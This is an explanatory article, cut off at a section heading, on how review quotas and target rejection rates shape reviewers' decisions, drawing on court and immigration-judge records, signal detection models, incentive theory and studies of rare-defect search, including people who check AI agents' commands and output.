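# Review quotas and target rejection rates: how they change reviewers' decisions

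## What review quotas and rejection targets are

A review quota is a number that an organisation sets for reviewers, such as how many cases they must finish, how many items they must refuse, or how often their verdicts must match someone else's. A target rejection rate is the share of items that managers expect or require a reviewer to refuse, flag or overrule. A reviewer here is any person or AI model that decides whether an item passes, such as a patent examiner, a police officer, an auditor, or someone who checks an AI system's output.

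Organisations set these numbers because approvals are hard to interpret. When a reviewer passes nearly everything, the organisation can't tell from the record whether the reviewer carefully checked good material or was rubber-stamping (approving items without examining them).

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides in secret whether the US government may spy on suspected terrorists and foreign agents, has faced this suspicion for years. According to The Japan Times' *U.S. spy court lists changes it forces in surveillance requests* (2013), critics called it a rubber stamp because it approved the vast majority of applications. Walton (2013), then the presiding judge, replied in letters to Congress that the commonly cited approval rate of more than 99% covers only final applications. The government normally sends a draft at least a week earlier, the court's lawyers raise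 objections, and the government may then amend the draft or drop it. In Walton's first count, for July to September 2013, 24.4% of matters changed substantively after the court intervened.

The two ways of counting still give very different rejection rates. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025. The federal courts' administrative office counts drafts instead, and includes physical searches. It recorded 257 proposed applications, of which the court granted 157, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied 3 in full. The court's rejection rate for that year could therefore be zero or about 39%, depending on whether one counts final applications or drafts and whether one treats a forced amendment as a rejection, and neither figure measures whether the judges objected to the right things.

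Software has the same problem on a larger scale. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs programs, and in its manual mode it asks the user's permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate proves little by itself, because most of the commands are probably harmless and users do reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test of whether people notice dangerous commands, which the approval rate can't show. Paid testers met one plainly dangerous command among ordinary ones and caught it 13.6% of the time. The exact figure deserves some caution, because Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces the prompts.

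A manager or regulator who worries about rubber-stamping tends to look first at the number of rejections. Rejections are already recorded and anyone can count them, whereas testing reviewers by planting dangerous commands takes money and planning.

Treating a high approval rate as a warning sign can be quite reasonable. The US Social Security Administration pays disability benefits. State agencies decide the claims, and claimants they refuse can go to an administrative law judge, an agency employee who hears the case afresh. Around 1980, Congress was worried that these judges granted too many claims and differed too much from one another. Appeals also provided a check only on refusals, because nobody appealed a grant. A study described in *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler*, a 1984 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, found that the agency's Appeals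 Council would more often have changed grants by judges who granted an above-average share of claims.

### Four kinds of target

Over about ten years, managers at Social Security used, or were accused of using, most of the types of quotas and targets that an organisation can set for reviewers.

- A *target rejection rate* concerns the share of items that fail, and when it works as a minimum it is a rejection floor. Simon Nash, a Social Security judge in Buffalo, alleged that the agency wanted judges to overturn 50% of the refusals that came before them, and so to turn down the other half, as Cane notes in the case brief *Nash v. Califano*.
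- A *volume target* is a required number of actions or finished cases in a period, whatever the verdicts. In 1975 the agency recommended 26 decisions per judge every four weeks, a figure that Nash challenged in the Second Circuit's *Nash v. Bowen* (1989).
- An *agreement target* is a required share of decisions that match those of a checker or a machine. Under a programme that began in 1981, judges on special review could leave it once the Appeals Council was stepping in to correct only 5% of their grants for three months running.
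- *Pay that rises with rejections* needs no fixed number at all. An invoice checker who keeps a commission on every charge struck from a bill works under this kind of incentive.

The incentive can also apply to the official who oversees the reviewers. The judges' association argued in 1984 that Louis Hays, who ran the hearings office, had a performance plan that included lower allowance rates among its goals, and that he got a better rating in the year the rates fell than in the year they did not. Hays denied that lowering the rate was a goal in its own right and said the plan aimed to improve decisions, which would probably bring the rate down.

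American courts have accepted targets for how many cases judges decide much more readily than pressure on how they decide them. The GAO's *Social Security Administration Policies for Managing Its Administrative Law Judges* (1981), a summary from the US government's audit office, already treated required caseloads and limits on reversals as separate questions. In Nash's case, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the goal of 26 decisions because a reasonable and flexible number does not "dictate the content of the decision". The court said that coercing judges into deciding more cases against claimants would be "a clear infringement of decisional independence", but Nash lost on that point too because the trial court had found no direct pressure to keep to a fixed percentage.

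A volume target is neutral only where both verdicts take about the same work. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Immigration judges pushed to deny asylum in new training* (2026) describes a requirement, dating from September 2025, that US immigration judges hear four to six cases a day, up from roughly three. It also describes training in which officials advised new judges to deny asylum without holding hearings. A judge who follows that advice gets through cases faster by denying asylum, so the volume target encourages denials even though it covers only the number of cases heard.

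### Written, informal and inferred targets

The requirement of four to six cases is an explicit performance standard, so a judge can know what it is. Many targets are vaguer. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Immigration Judges Pushed to Deny Asylum* (2026) cites people familiar with the training who said officials told about three dozen new judges to grant asylum only in rare circumstances. That instruction contains no percentage, but it is hard to see how a judge could follow it and grant half the claims. Police quotas are often like this. *Police Quotas* (Ossei-Owusu, 2021) counts informal measures as well as formal ones, and notes that police leaders typically deny having either.

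The record of the Social Security litigation shows in unusual detail how both sides saw an informal target. Hays wrote on an internal memorandum that the only goal was to improve quality and consistency, not to reduce the rate at which judges granted claims. But Hays also told the judges of a perception that their allowance rates were "untenable", and described a fall in the rates as "good news". The office called its budget projections of allowance rates "goals". Two judges from Fort Smith, Arkansas, whose office granted about 90% of claims, testified that a trainer had told them they could escape scrutiny by lowering their rates to the national average of 45–55%. The trainer testified to having only given the average when one of them asked. Reviewers had found real deficiencies in the Fort Smith decisions, so the concern about quality was not just a pretext. The U.S. District Court for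 the District of Columbia nevertheless thought that the evidence as a whole "strongly" suggested an ulterior goal of reducing allowance rates, though the government won the case.

Reviewers may also infer a target from who gets promoted or dismissed. On 1 December 2025 the Trump administration fired a group of New York immigration judges. According to TRAC (2025), a data centre at Syracuse University, these judges had granted asylum 85.5% of the time on average. That was more than 20 percentage points above the city's earlier average. Emmett Soper, a Virginia judge whom the administration had also fired, told NOTUS that the same facts often allow either decision, and that when judges are under threat of dismissal, "it's only human to be cognizant of that".

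But this is an inference. A policy analyst told Michigan Public (2025) that it was hard to know why judges lost their jobs without the explanations. Law360's *Judges See An Immigration Court Gutted From Inside* describes a Boston judge, Pappas, who lost the job despite denying 76% of asylum claims, compared with a national average of 58%. The Justice Department told Borderless' *Immigration Courts Were Never Independent. Why the President Is Testing the Limits* (2026) that it was restoring integrity by hearing cases "fairly, expeditiously, and uniformly".

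The rejection rate does not settle the matter either. TRAC found that judges were denying 94.1% of asylum claims nationally by June 2026, but the administration had by then replaced many of the judges, and a rate can also move because the law or the mix of cases has changed. Rates also vary widely between judges. Documented's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* found grant rates from 3.9% to 96.5% among 63 judges in New York.

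### The basic terms

Suppose a worker at a packing station checks 200 eggs for cracks by holding each one up to a lamp. Ten of the eggs are cracked, so the defect rate, the share of items that ought to fail, is 5%. The worker rejects 16 eggs, which makes the rejection rate 8%. Eight of those 16 are cracked, and the other eight are sound, so they are wrongful rejections. The two cracked eggs that the worker packed are missed defects. The hit rate, the share of rejections that are justified, is 8 out of 16, or 50%. For police searches or tax audits, the hit rate is the share that find something.

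The worker's threshold is how suspicious an egg must look before the worker discards it. If the worker becomes stricter and discards every egg with a faint line on it, they might discard 36 eggs, nine of them cracked. The worker then misses one fewer cracked egg but wrongly rejects 19 more sound ones, and the hit rate falls to 25%. A brighter lamp instead improves discrimination, which is how well the worker can tell cracked eggs from sound ones at any threshold. With the better lamp, the worker might discard ten eggs, nine of them cracked.

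Suppose a camera now labels the eggs first and the worker checks the labels. If the worker changes six of the 200 labels, the override rate is 3%. That is excellent work if those six were the camera's only mistakes, but poor work if the camera made 30.

A manager who counts the eggs in the discard tray learns only the rejection rate. To find out how many defects were missed, someone has to recheck the eggs that passed. A worker who left the lamp off and set aside 16 eggs at random would also have a rejection rate of 8%, but those 16 would include, on average, fewer than one cracked egg.

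### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Campbell's law describes what happens when people come under pressure over a number such as a review quota or target rejection rate. The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in the 1970s that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved, which a department can raise by not recording complaints it has not solved.

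Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In the early 1970s the Bank of England relied on a stable statistical relationship between the money supply, incomes and interest rates, which broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls writing in a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference that when a government relies on an observed statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse".

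The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. It leaves out that the regularity may have been real under the arrangements in force when the data were collected, as Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* The link between high allowance rates and errors at Social Security may well have been of this kind. Once judges know that a high rate brings trouble, they can lower it by refusing more claims without getting any better at deciding them, so the manager learns less from a low rate than before. Campbell's law adds the harm to claimants whom a judge refuses just to lower the rate.

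### Inspection rates and rejection rates

An inspection rate, the share of items that someone checks, is easy to confuse with a rejection rate, the share of checked items that fail. An egg business may decide to check one box in four and leave the checker free to pass or fail each one. If the rule were instead that one box in four must fail, the checker would have to reject boxes even on a day when every egg was sound.

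A review quota can create pressure to reject, as one did at Social Security. Under a 1981 programme, the Appeals Council was to review 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a judge's grants, depending on how often it had found reason to step in. It did not have to overturn any of them. But the agency at first chose judges by their allowance rates, and the 106 judges who granted 70% or more of claims, about 13% of all judges, started at 100% review. The way for them to avoid review was to grant fewer claims. One judge testified to feeling compelled to practise "defensive adjudication". The agency stopped choosing judges by allowance rate in 1982. In 1984 it dropped the review of individual judges and enlarged its national random sample, in which a judge's decisions do not affect the chance of inspection.

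The fields with the best evidence on reviewers use different kinds of target. Patent examiners earn credits for finished work, police officers may have to make a certain number of stops or arrests, content moderators are scored on accuracy, some auditors gain from what they find, and people who oversee AI systems increasingly face questions about their override rates. A result from one of these settings may not hold in another. For example, even if patent examiners do less thorough work under a volume target, they might behave differently if their managers told them to refuse a third of all applications and set no time limit.

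## How a required rejection rate changes which items are rejected

If a manager tells reviewers to reject a tenth of the items they see, the reviewers still choose which ones to reject. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and instruments pick out faint signals among noise, shows how the quota can affect that choice. Researchers already apply the theory to people who oversee AI. For example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats watching an AI system for problems as a signal detection task.

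### The signal detection model

Suppose a company has 1,000 invoices to check and 20 of them contain an overcharge, so the defect rate, p, is 2%. The model assigns each invoice a score for how suspicious it makes the reviewer. In the simplest version, the scores for sound invoices follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores for overcharged invoices follow a bell curve of the same width with a higher average.

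The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses it to measure discrimination in people and machines. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell overcharged invoices from sound ones. With a d′ of 2, the average overcharged invoice looks more suspicious than about 98% of the sound ones, but some overcharged invoices still look sound because the curves overlap.

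The reviewer rejects every invoice whose suspicion exceeds a threshold, c. Two shares follow from d′ and c. H is the share of defects that the reviewer catches, and F is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly rejects:

H = Φ(d′ − c)

F = Φ(−c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Lowering the threshold raises both H and F. The rejection rate adds up the defective and the sound items that the reviewer rejects:

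rejection rate = pH + (1 − p)F

A target fixes this sum but not H or F individually. Suppose the company sets a floor of 10%, so the reviewer must reject at least 100 of the 1,000 invoices. A perfect reviewer rejects the 20 overcharges but must also reject 80 sound invoices to reach 100. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 has to lower the threshold to about 1.36, and then catches about 15 overcharges and rejects about 85 sound invoices. Someone who rejects 100 invoices at random also meets the floor, but catches only about 2 overcharges and rejects about 98 sound invoices.

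| Reviewer | Overcharges caught | Overcharges missed | Sound invoices rejected | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, 10% floor | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20% |
| d′ = 2, 10% floor | 15 | 5 | 85 | 15% |
| Random, 10% floor | 2 | 18 | 98 | 2% |
| d′ = 2, threshold of 2, no floor | 10 | 10 | 22 | 31% |
| Accepts everything, no floor | 0 | 20 | 0 | – |

Among the three reviewers subject to the floor, H ranges from 10% to 100%, while F stays between 8% and 10%. When defects are rare, nearly all items are sound, so the rejection rate depends mostly on how many sound items the reviewer rejects.

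Counting mistakes doesn't help much either, because the reviewer who accepts everything makes only 20 in 1,000 (98% accuracy), while the reviewer with a d′ of 2 makes about 32 with a threshold of 2 and about 90 under the rejection floor. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that studies of AI-assisted decisions often measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, and so can miss changes in people's thresholds caused by a system's design. Experts' thresholds also shifted.

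Someone who knows both H and F can separate the threshold from discrimination. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the standard formula:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a position on the bell curve. Under the floor, the reviewer with an H of 74% and an F of 8.7% gets 0.64 + 1.36 = 2. Without the floor, H is 50% and F is 2.3%, which gives 0 + 2 = 2. The floor has made the reviewer stricter but no better at spotting overcharges. But the calculation needs items whose right answers are known, and a company that sees only the rejections doesn't have them.

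### What the extra rejections cost

Without a floor, the reviewer with a threshold of 2 rejects about 32 invoices, 10 of them overcharged. The floor adds about 68 rejections. Roughly 5 of these invoices are overcharged and 63 are sound, so the reviewer rejects about 13 sound invoices for each extra overcharge caught. The floor is therefore worthwhile only if missing an overcharge does more than about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a sound invoice.

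That figure is an average, and the last few rejections are a worse bargain than the first. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives a rule for the best threshold. If correct decisions carry no extra reward, the reviewer should reject an item when its likelihood ratio exceeds this value:

β* = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a wrongful rejection / cost of a missed defect)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a given level of suspicion is among defective items than among sound ones. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, it is about 7.4 at a threshold of 2. Sound invoices outnumber overcharged ones by 49 to 1, so invoices right at that threshold include 49 / 7.4, or about 6.6, sound ones for each overcharged one. At the threshold of 1.36 that the floor requires, there are about 24 sound invoices for each overcharged one.

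A manager who requires reviewers to reject at least 10% of invoices is in effect treating missing an overcharge as about 24 times as bad as rejecting a sound invoice, probably without having thought about it. If the true ratio is 15, the 10% minimum is better than the reviewer's old threshold, but a lower minimum would be better still. If the true ratio is 7, the old threshold was already about right and the minimum does harm.

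### Small batches and unknown defect rates

Economists have studied quotas as a way to get honest reports from people whose interests differ from their employer's. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, considered people who make the same kind of decision many times. Each person can give each answer only a fixed number of times, set to match how often that answer is really true. Someone who exaggerates on one case then has to give something up on another, and over many cases it becomes best to be about as truthful as the limits allow.

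The theory assumes that whoever sets the budget knows the true frequencies and that there are many cases. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) analyzes what happens when these assumptions fail. With two possible verdicts and one reviewer who knows all the right answers, the share of wrong verdicts equals the gap between the quota and the true share in the batch. In the invoice example, the quota was 10% and the true share was 2%, so the perfect reviewer gave 80 wrong verdicts in 1,000.

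Even a target that equals the defect rate causes errors if the batches are small. Suppose the company divides its invoices into batches of 50 and requires at least one rejection per batch, which matches the 2% defect rate. The chance that a batch contains no overcharge is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, and in those batches the reviewer can only meet the minimum by rejecting a sound invoice. Across 20 such batches, a perfect reviewer would wrongly reject about seven invoices on average. If the company instead required 20 rejections from the whole 1,000, the same reviewer would wrongly reject only about two on average.

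Ball and Kattwinkel show that the expected share of wrong decisions under a quota shrinks as the number of cases grows. With two verdicts and a quota equal to the true long-run rate, that share is at most 1/(2√K), where K is the number of cases. If a doctor with 100 patients has a prescribing quota, at most five patients are expected to get the wrong medication. With 10,000 patients, the expected share is at most 0.5%. An organisation that insists on a target should therefore apply it over a year rather than a day.

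Pooling more cases doesn't correct a wrong target. To set the right target, the manager has to know the defect rate, and in many kinds of review nobody knows it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that for many decisions about AI outputs, it will be difficult, if not impossible, to identify the unbiased true outcome.

Ball and Kattwinkel prove that, without payments, no scheme for tying decisions together gets the verdicts right over even a small range of possible defect rates, unless the reviewers wanted to give the right verdicts anyway. They also find flaws in two natural alternatives to a fixed quota. If a manager requires a range, such as 1% to 5%, a reviewer who prefers to reject little will stop at 1%. If the manager instead lets reviewers decide freely for a while and sets the quota from the results, they can skew their early verdicts to get an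 easier quota later.

### Why a fixed share hides changes in the defect rate

Suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 2 always rejects the 100 most suspicious invoices in every 1,000, while the number of overcharges changes from month to month.

| Defect rate | Rejected | Overcharges caught | Overcharges missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| 2% | 100 | 15 | 5 |
| 6% | 100 | 41 | 19 |

The rejection rate is 10% in all three months. When the defect rate triples from 2% to 6%, the number of missed overcharges nearly quadruples, and a manager who looks only at the rejection rate sees no change. The threshold also rises, from about 1.36 to 1.53, because a larger number of highly suspicious invoices compete for the 100 rejections, so some invoices that the reviewer would have rejected in the earlier month now pass.

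The same calculation applies to a classifier, a program that gives each item a score, if an engineer sets it to flag the top-scoring 10%. This setting keeps the workload steady for the people who handle the flags, but the flagged share doesn't measure how common the problem is, because the engineer chose the 10%.

With a fixed threshold, the number of rejections does carry some information. At a threshold of 2, the reviewer would reject about 25, 32 and 51 invoices in the three months. If the company has measured H and F on invoices with known answers, it can even rearrange the formula for the rejection rate and estimate the defect rate:

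p = (rejection rate − F) / (H − F)

For the middle month this gives (3.23% − 2.28%) / (50% − 2.28%), or 2%. The estimate is wrong if suppliers find new ways to overcharge that are harder to spot, because H then falls unnoticed.

A floor differs slightly from a fixed share because reviewers may reject more than it requires, but in practice this may not help much. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 whose own threshold is 2 would reject 10% of invoices unprompted only if about 16% of them were overcharged. At any lower defect rate, the reviewer has to reject extra invoices to meet a 10% floor, so the company sees the same 10%.

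### Effort that nobody measures

So far the reviewer's d′ has stayed at 2 whatever the target, but a target can also change d′ by changing how carefully the reviewer reads. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some parts of the work. One example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills the tests cover.

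Holmstrom and Milgrom model a worker who divides attention between a measured activity and an unmeasured one, and who cares only about the total amount of work. Up to a point, the worker finds the work pleasant enough to do for a fixed wage and will happily split the time as the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured activity, the worker moves all their attention to it, because time spent on the other activity earns nothing extra. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the employer then gets nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that in this situation a fixed wage is better for the employer than any bonus, even with a worker who doesn't mind risk.

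A quota counts rejections, not how carefully the reviewer reads. A reviewer who rejects items at random can reach 100 rejections just as a careful one can, and in less time. A less extreme reviewer might read faster. If that lowers d′ from 2 to 1, a reviewer who meets the 10% floor catches only seven or eight overcharges, fewer than the 10 that the same person caught with no floor. The floor increases the number of overcharges caught only if d′ stays above about 1.3.

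The complete switch of attention comes from the assumption that time on one activity is a perfect substitute for time on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general version allows for activities that help each other, in which case rewarding the measured one can be a good idea. The effect of a rejection target therefore depends heavily on whether careful reading is the easiest way for a reviewer to reach it. Finding a real overcharge may be quicker than inventing one if a rejection needs a specific written reason that someone else will check, but not if it needs only a click.

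Employers who pay by the piece often know this. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing and that firms that use them tend to monitor quality carefully.

### When a floor can help

Some reviewers would not read carefully if left alone, contrary to what the argument from lost effort assumes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks drafts written by an AI system and wants to minimise the total time lost. In the worked example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, and it wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts are defective. At a defect rate of 2%, the worker should spend about four minutes on each draft.

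But a missed defect often takes up other people's time instead of the worker's. If the worker loses only 60 of the 600 minutes, the break-even defect rate rises to 10%, and at 2% the worker doesn't check at all. Lijo also ran an experiment with an AI model as the reviewer. When Lijo told the model that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. This is weak evidence about people, because it comes from one model whose instructions stated the costs explicitly.

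Paying reviewers for accuracy is an expensive way to get them to read carefully when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of invoices are defective and the company pays a dollar for each correct verdict. A reviewer who accepts everything unread earns 98 cents per invoice on average, and perfect reading adds only two cents. If the defect rate falls to 0.2%, perfect reading adds a fifth of a cent, so the company has to pay ten times as much per correct verdict to keep the same incentive. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the payment must grow in this way whenever it rises linearly with accuracy, and that more elaborate accuracy-based payments also have to grow without limit as errors become rarer. Their remedy is to plant tasks with known errors. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which describes earlier research by Hamsa Bastani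 and Gérard Cachon, some companies may prefer less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

A minimum rejection rate puts the same pressure on reviewers however rare the defects are, and there is a good argument that it can make some of them read the items they review. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, describes an agent who can choose left, middle or right. The middle is the safe choice for an uninformed agent, with an expected loss of 3, while going left or right blindly loses 7. An agent who knows the facts loses nothing, so finding out is worth 3. If the employer forbids the middle, an informed agent loses 1 on average, because the middle is sometimes right, and an uninformed one loses 7. Finding out is then worth 6, so an agent will start to do it if the effort is equivalent to a loss of between 3 and 6. For such an agent, the ban is worth having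 if the effort is below 4, counting both the employer's losses and the agent's.

A rejection floor also removes the safe option of accepting everything. Suppose a reviewer loses 10 points for each missed overcharge and one point for each wrongful rejection. Without a floor, a reviewer who accepts everything unread loses 200 points. Reading with a threshold of 2 cuts the loss to about 122, saving about 78 points. Under the 10% floor, a reviewer loses about 278 points by rejecting at random and about 137 by reading, so reading saves about 141.

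A reviewer who cares about these losses, but finds reading as unpleasant as losing 100 points, will therefore read only if there is a floor, which cuts the company's loss from 200 to 137. With a conscientious reviewer who was reading anyway, the floor raises the loss from 122 to 137. A reviewer who doesn't care at all will meet the floor by rejecting items at random, which raises the loss from 200 to 278. Szalay's general result is similar, in that taking away the safe option can help with people who care somewhat about being right, but not with those who care very little or a great deal.

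Another kind of reviewer reads carefully but hates to refuse anyone. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, give the strongest formal defence of quotas for cases like this. In their example, a chief executive has to cut staff and relies on a division manager's evaluations. The manager wants the firm to do well but also has a preference, unknown to the chief executive, about the size of the division. If the chief executive commits to cutting 10% whatever the evaluations show, the manager can influence only who goes, and on that question they both want the same thing. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a quota gives the best protection against the worst case when the employer knows neither the expert's bias nor what evidence the expert could produce.

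This is a good reason for a floor if the reviewer's bias is only about how many items to refuse. A floor doesn't help with a reviewer who favours particular suppliers, because that bias affects which invoices fail. The model also leaves out the effort of gathering evidence, so it doesn't show how to correct a reviewer who doesn't want to read the invoices.

A floor is much easier to justify when rejections are quick to check. Suppose a rejected invoice goes to a second person, who spends 10 minutes on it and releases it if it is sound, and a missed overcharge loses 600 minutes, as in Lijo's example. The floor's 63 extra wrongful rejections then take 630 minutes, while the extra overcharges it catches save nearly 2,900. With these figures, the best threshold for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 would send about a fifth of all invoices for a second look, so a 10% floor would be too low. This all depends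 on the second person checking each invoice properly, because if they uphold every rejection, suppliers bear the cost of the wrongful ones.

A second person who checks the rejected invoices can also spot a reviewer who rejects at random, because about 2 in 100 of that reviewer's rejections are justified, compared with 15 in 100 for the careful reviewer. This comparison is fairer when all reviewers reject the same share of similar invoices, because the one with the highest hit rate has then also caught the most overcharges. When rejection rates differ, a reviewer can have a higher hit rate and catch less. In the table of reviewers, the one with a threshold of 2 has a hit rate of 31% but catches fewer overcharges than the same reviewer under the floor, whose hit rate is 15%. The second person still doesn't see the five overcharges among the 900 invoices that passed.

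An organisation can also make reviewers stricter without setting a number. Li (2001), in *A Theory of Conservatism*, studied groups whose members each gather too little evidence because they rely on the others. Such a group can give each member more reason to investigate by committing to decide against the option it favours unless the evidence for that option is overwhelming. Under this rule, reviewers who tend to accept invoices would reject an invoice unless the supplier had clearly documented the charge. As with a minimum rejection rate, some sound invoices would be rejected, but the number of rejections could still rise and fall with the number of bad invoices.

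## How expecting rejections changes judgment without any reward

Reviewers can also infer the defect rate from a target rejection rate. Someone who hears that reviewers should reject 10% of invoices will probably conclude that about 10% are bad, even if nobody checks who reaches the figure. That belief alone should affect their decisions, because the best threshold depends on the defect rate. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 should use a threshold of 1 when half the items are defective, which misses 16% of the defects. When only 2% are defective, the best threshold is about 2.95, which misses 83% of the defects.

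Psychologists have tested how far people behave like this by varying either the actual share of defects or the share people expect, usually without rewarding either verdict.

### Rare defects

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed the target 7% of the time when it appeared in half the images, but 30% of the time when it appeared in only 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes.

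Most of the effect seems to be a shift in people's threshold for saying they have found something. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a task in which 1–30% of the images contained something to find with a similar task in which about half did. People's thresholds were 1.8 standard deviations higher when the items were rare, a very large difference. Their ability to tell images with an item from those without one differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The direction of the threshold shift is hardly in doubt, but 1.8 may be too high because smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

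People may also stop looking too soon. Suppose a searcher catches 80% of weapons and wrongly flags 10% of harmless bags. If they start giving up halfway through each image, both figures halve and their d′ falls from about 2.1 to 1.4. Caruso and colleagues found no such fall on average, which suggests that early stopping is not the main cause in most of these tasks. Forcing people to answer more slowly also didn't eliminate the effect. For displays with moving items, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also rejects early stopping as the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search displays, 10% or 50% of which contained the item, and they attribute most of the misses to wandering attention.

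Cancer is much rarer in screening than targets are in most laboratory tasks, with only three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes a study in which researchers slipped extra cases into the ordinary work of a practice with 14 radiologists, raising the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported noticing an extra case. The practice missed more cancers than six of its radiologists did in a laboratory session where cancers were common. The laboratory also differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

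There are exceptions. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, asked radiologists and novices to look for three kinds of lesion, which appeared in 2% to 40% of images. The novices missed all three about equally often, while the radiologists missed the most common kind most often.

### When the defects become rarer

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that people apply a category more broadly as examples of it become rarer. This is the opposite of what the low-prevalence effect suggests, which is that reviewers become more lenient as the work they check improves. The researchers showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. When the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50%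 to 6% for some of the students, those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Another 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to see neutral ones as threats.

The last of the seven studies is the closest to real review work. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board, which decides whether research on people may go ahead. Each student approved or rejected 240 short proposals, which earlier raters had sorted into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal involved giving people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually cause itching. For one group, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and those students then became more likely to reject the ambiguous ones.

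This was hard to prevent. Students who were told in advance that blue dots would become less common shifted anyway. In another study, with 91 students, the researchers told some to answer the same way whenever they saw the same dot again, and offered some of those a $10 prize for being among the five most consistent. The instruction alone didn't reduce the effect. With the prize, the effect was about 30% smaller than with no instruction, based on the statistical model's coefficients, but still clear. A sudden drop in blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common instead, the students called fewer of the borderline ones blue.

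The participants were small groups of students at one university. The questions had no objectively right answers, so Levari and colleagues couldn't calculate d′ in the usual way, and it's debatable whether rejecting the itching study was a mistake.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback explained why the two lines of research disagreed. They repeated the dot task online with 51 people, who each did it once with feedback after every answer and once without. The share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the dots blue, as in the original study. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue, as in the low-prevalence effect. Their ability to tell the colors apart stayed about the same in both cases. A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded shapes from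 bumpy ones, gave a similar result, except that people who had the feedback session first did not widen the category afterwards.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people track how often they have said yes and, if they get feedback, what mistakes they have made. A reviewer without feedback notices that rejections have become scarce and starts to reject more, in effect working to a private target rejection rate. A reviewer with feedback notices that most of their mistakes are now wrongful rejections and becomes more lenient. A manager who sends reviewers their rejection rates every month, but can't tell them which verdicts were wrong, would probably strengthen the habit of working to a target.

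This widening of categories has limits. Caruso and colleagues describe later experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, in which people without feedback didn't become more lenient when cases were rare, but didn't reliably become stricter either. The effect seems to depend on judging items one by one against a vague standard, which is more like reviewing research proposals than screening luggage for guns.

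### Decisions that alternate

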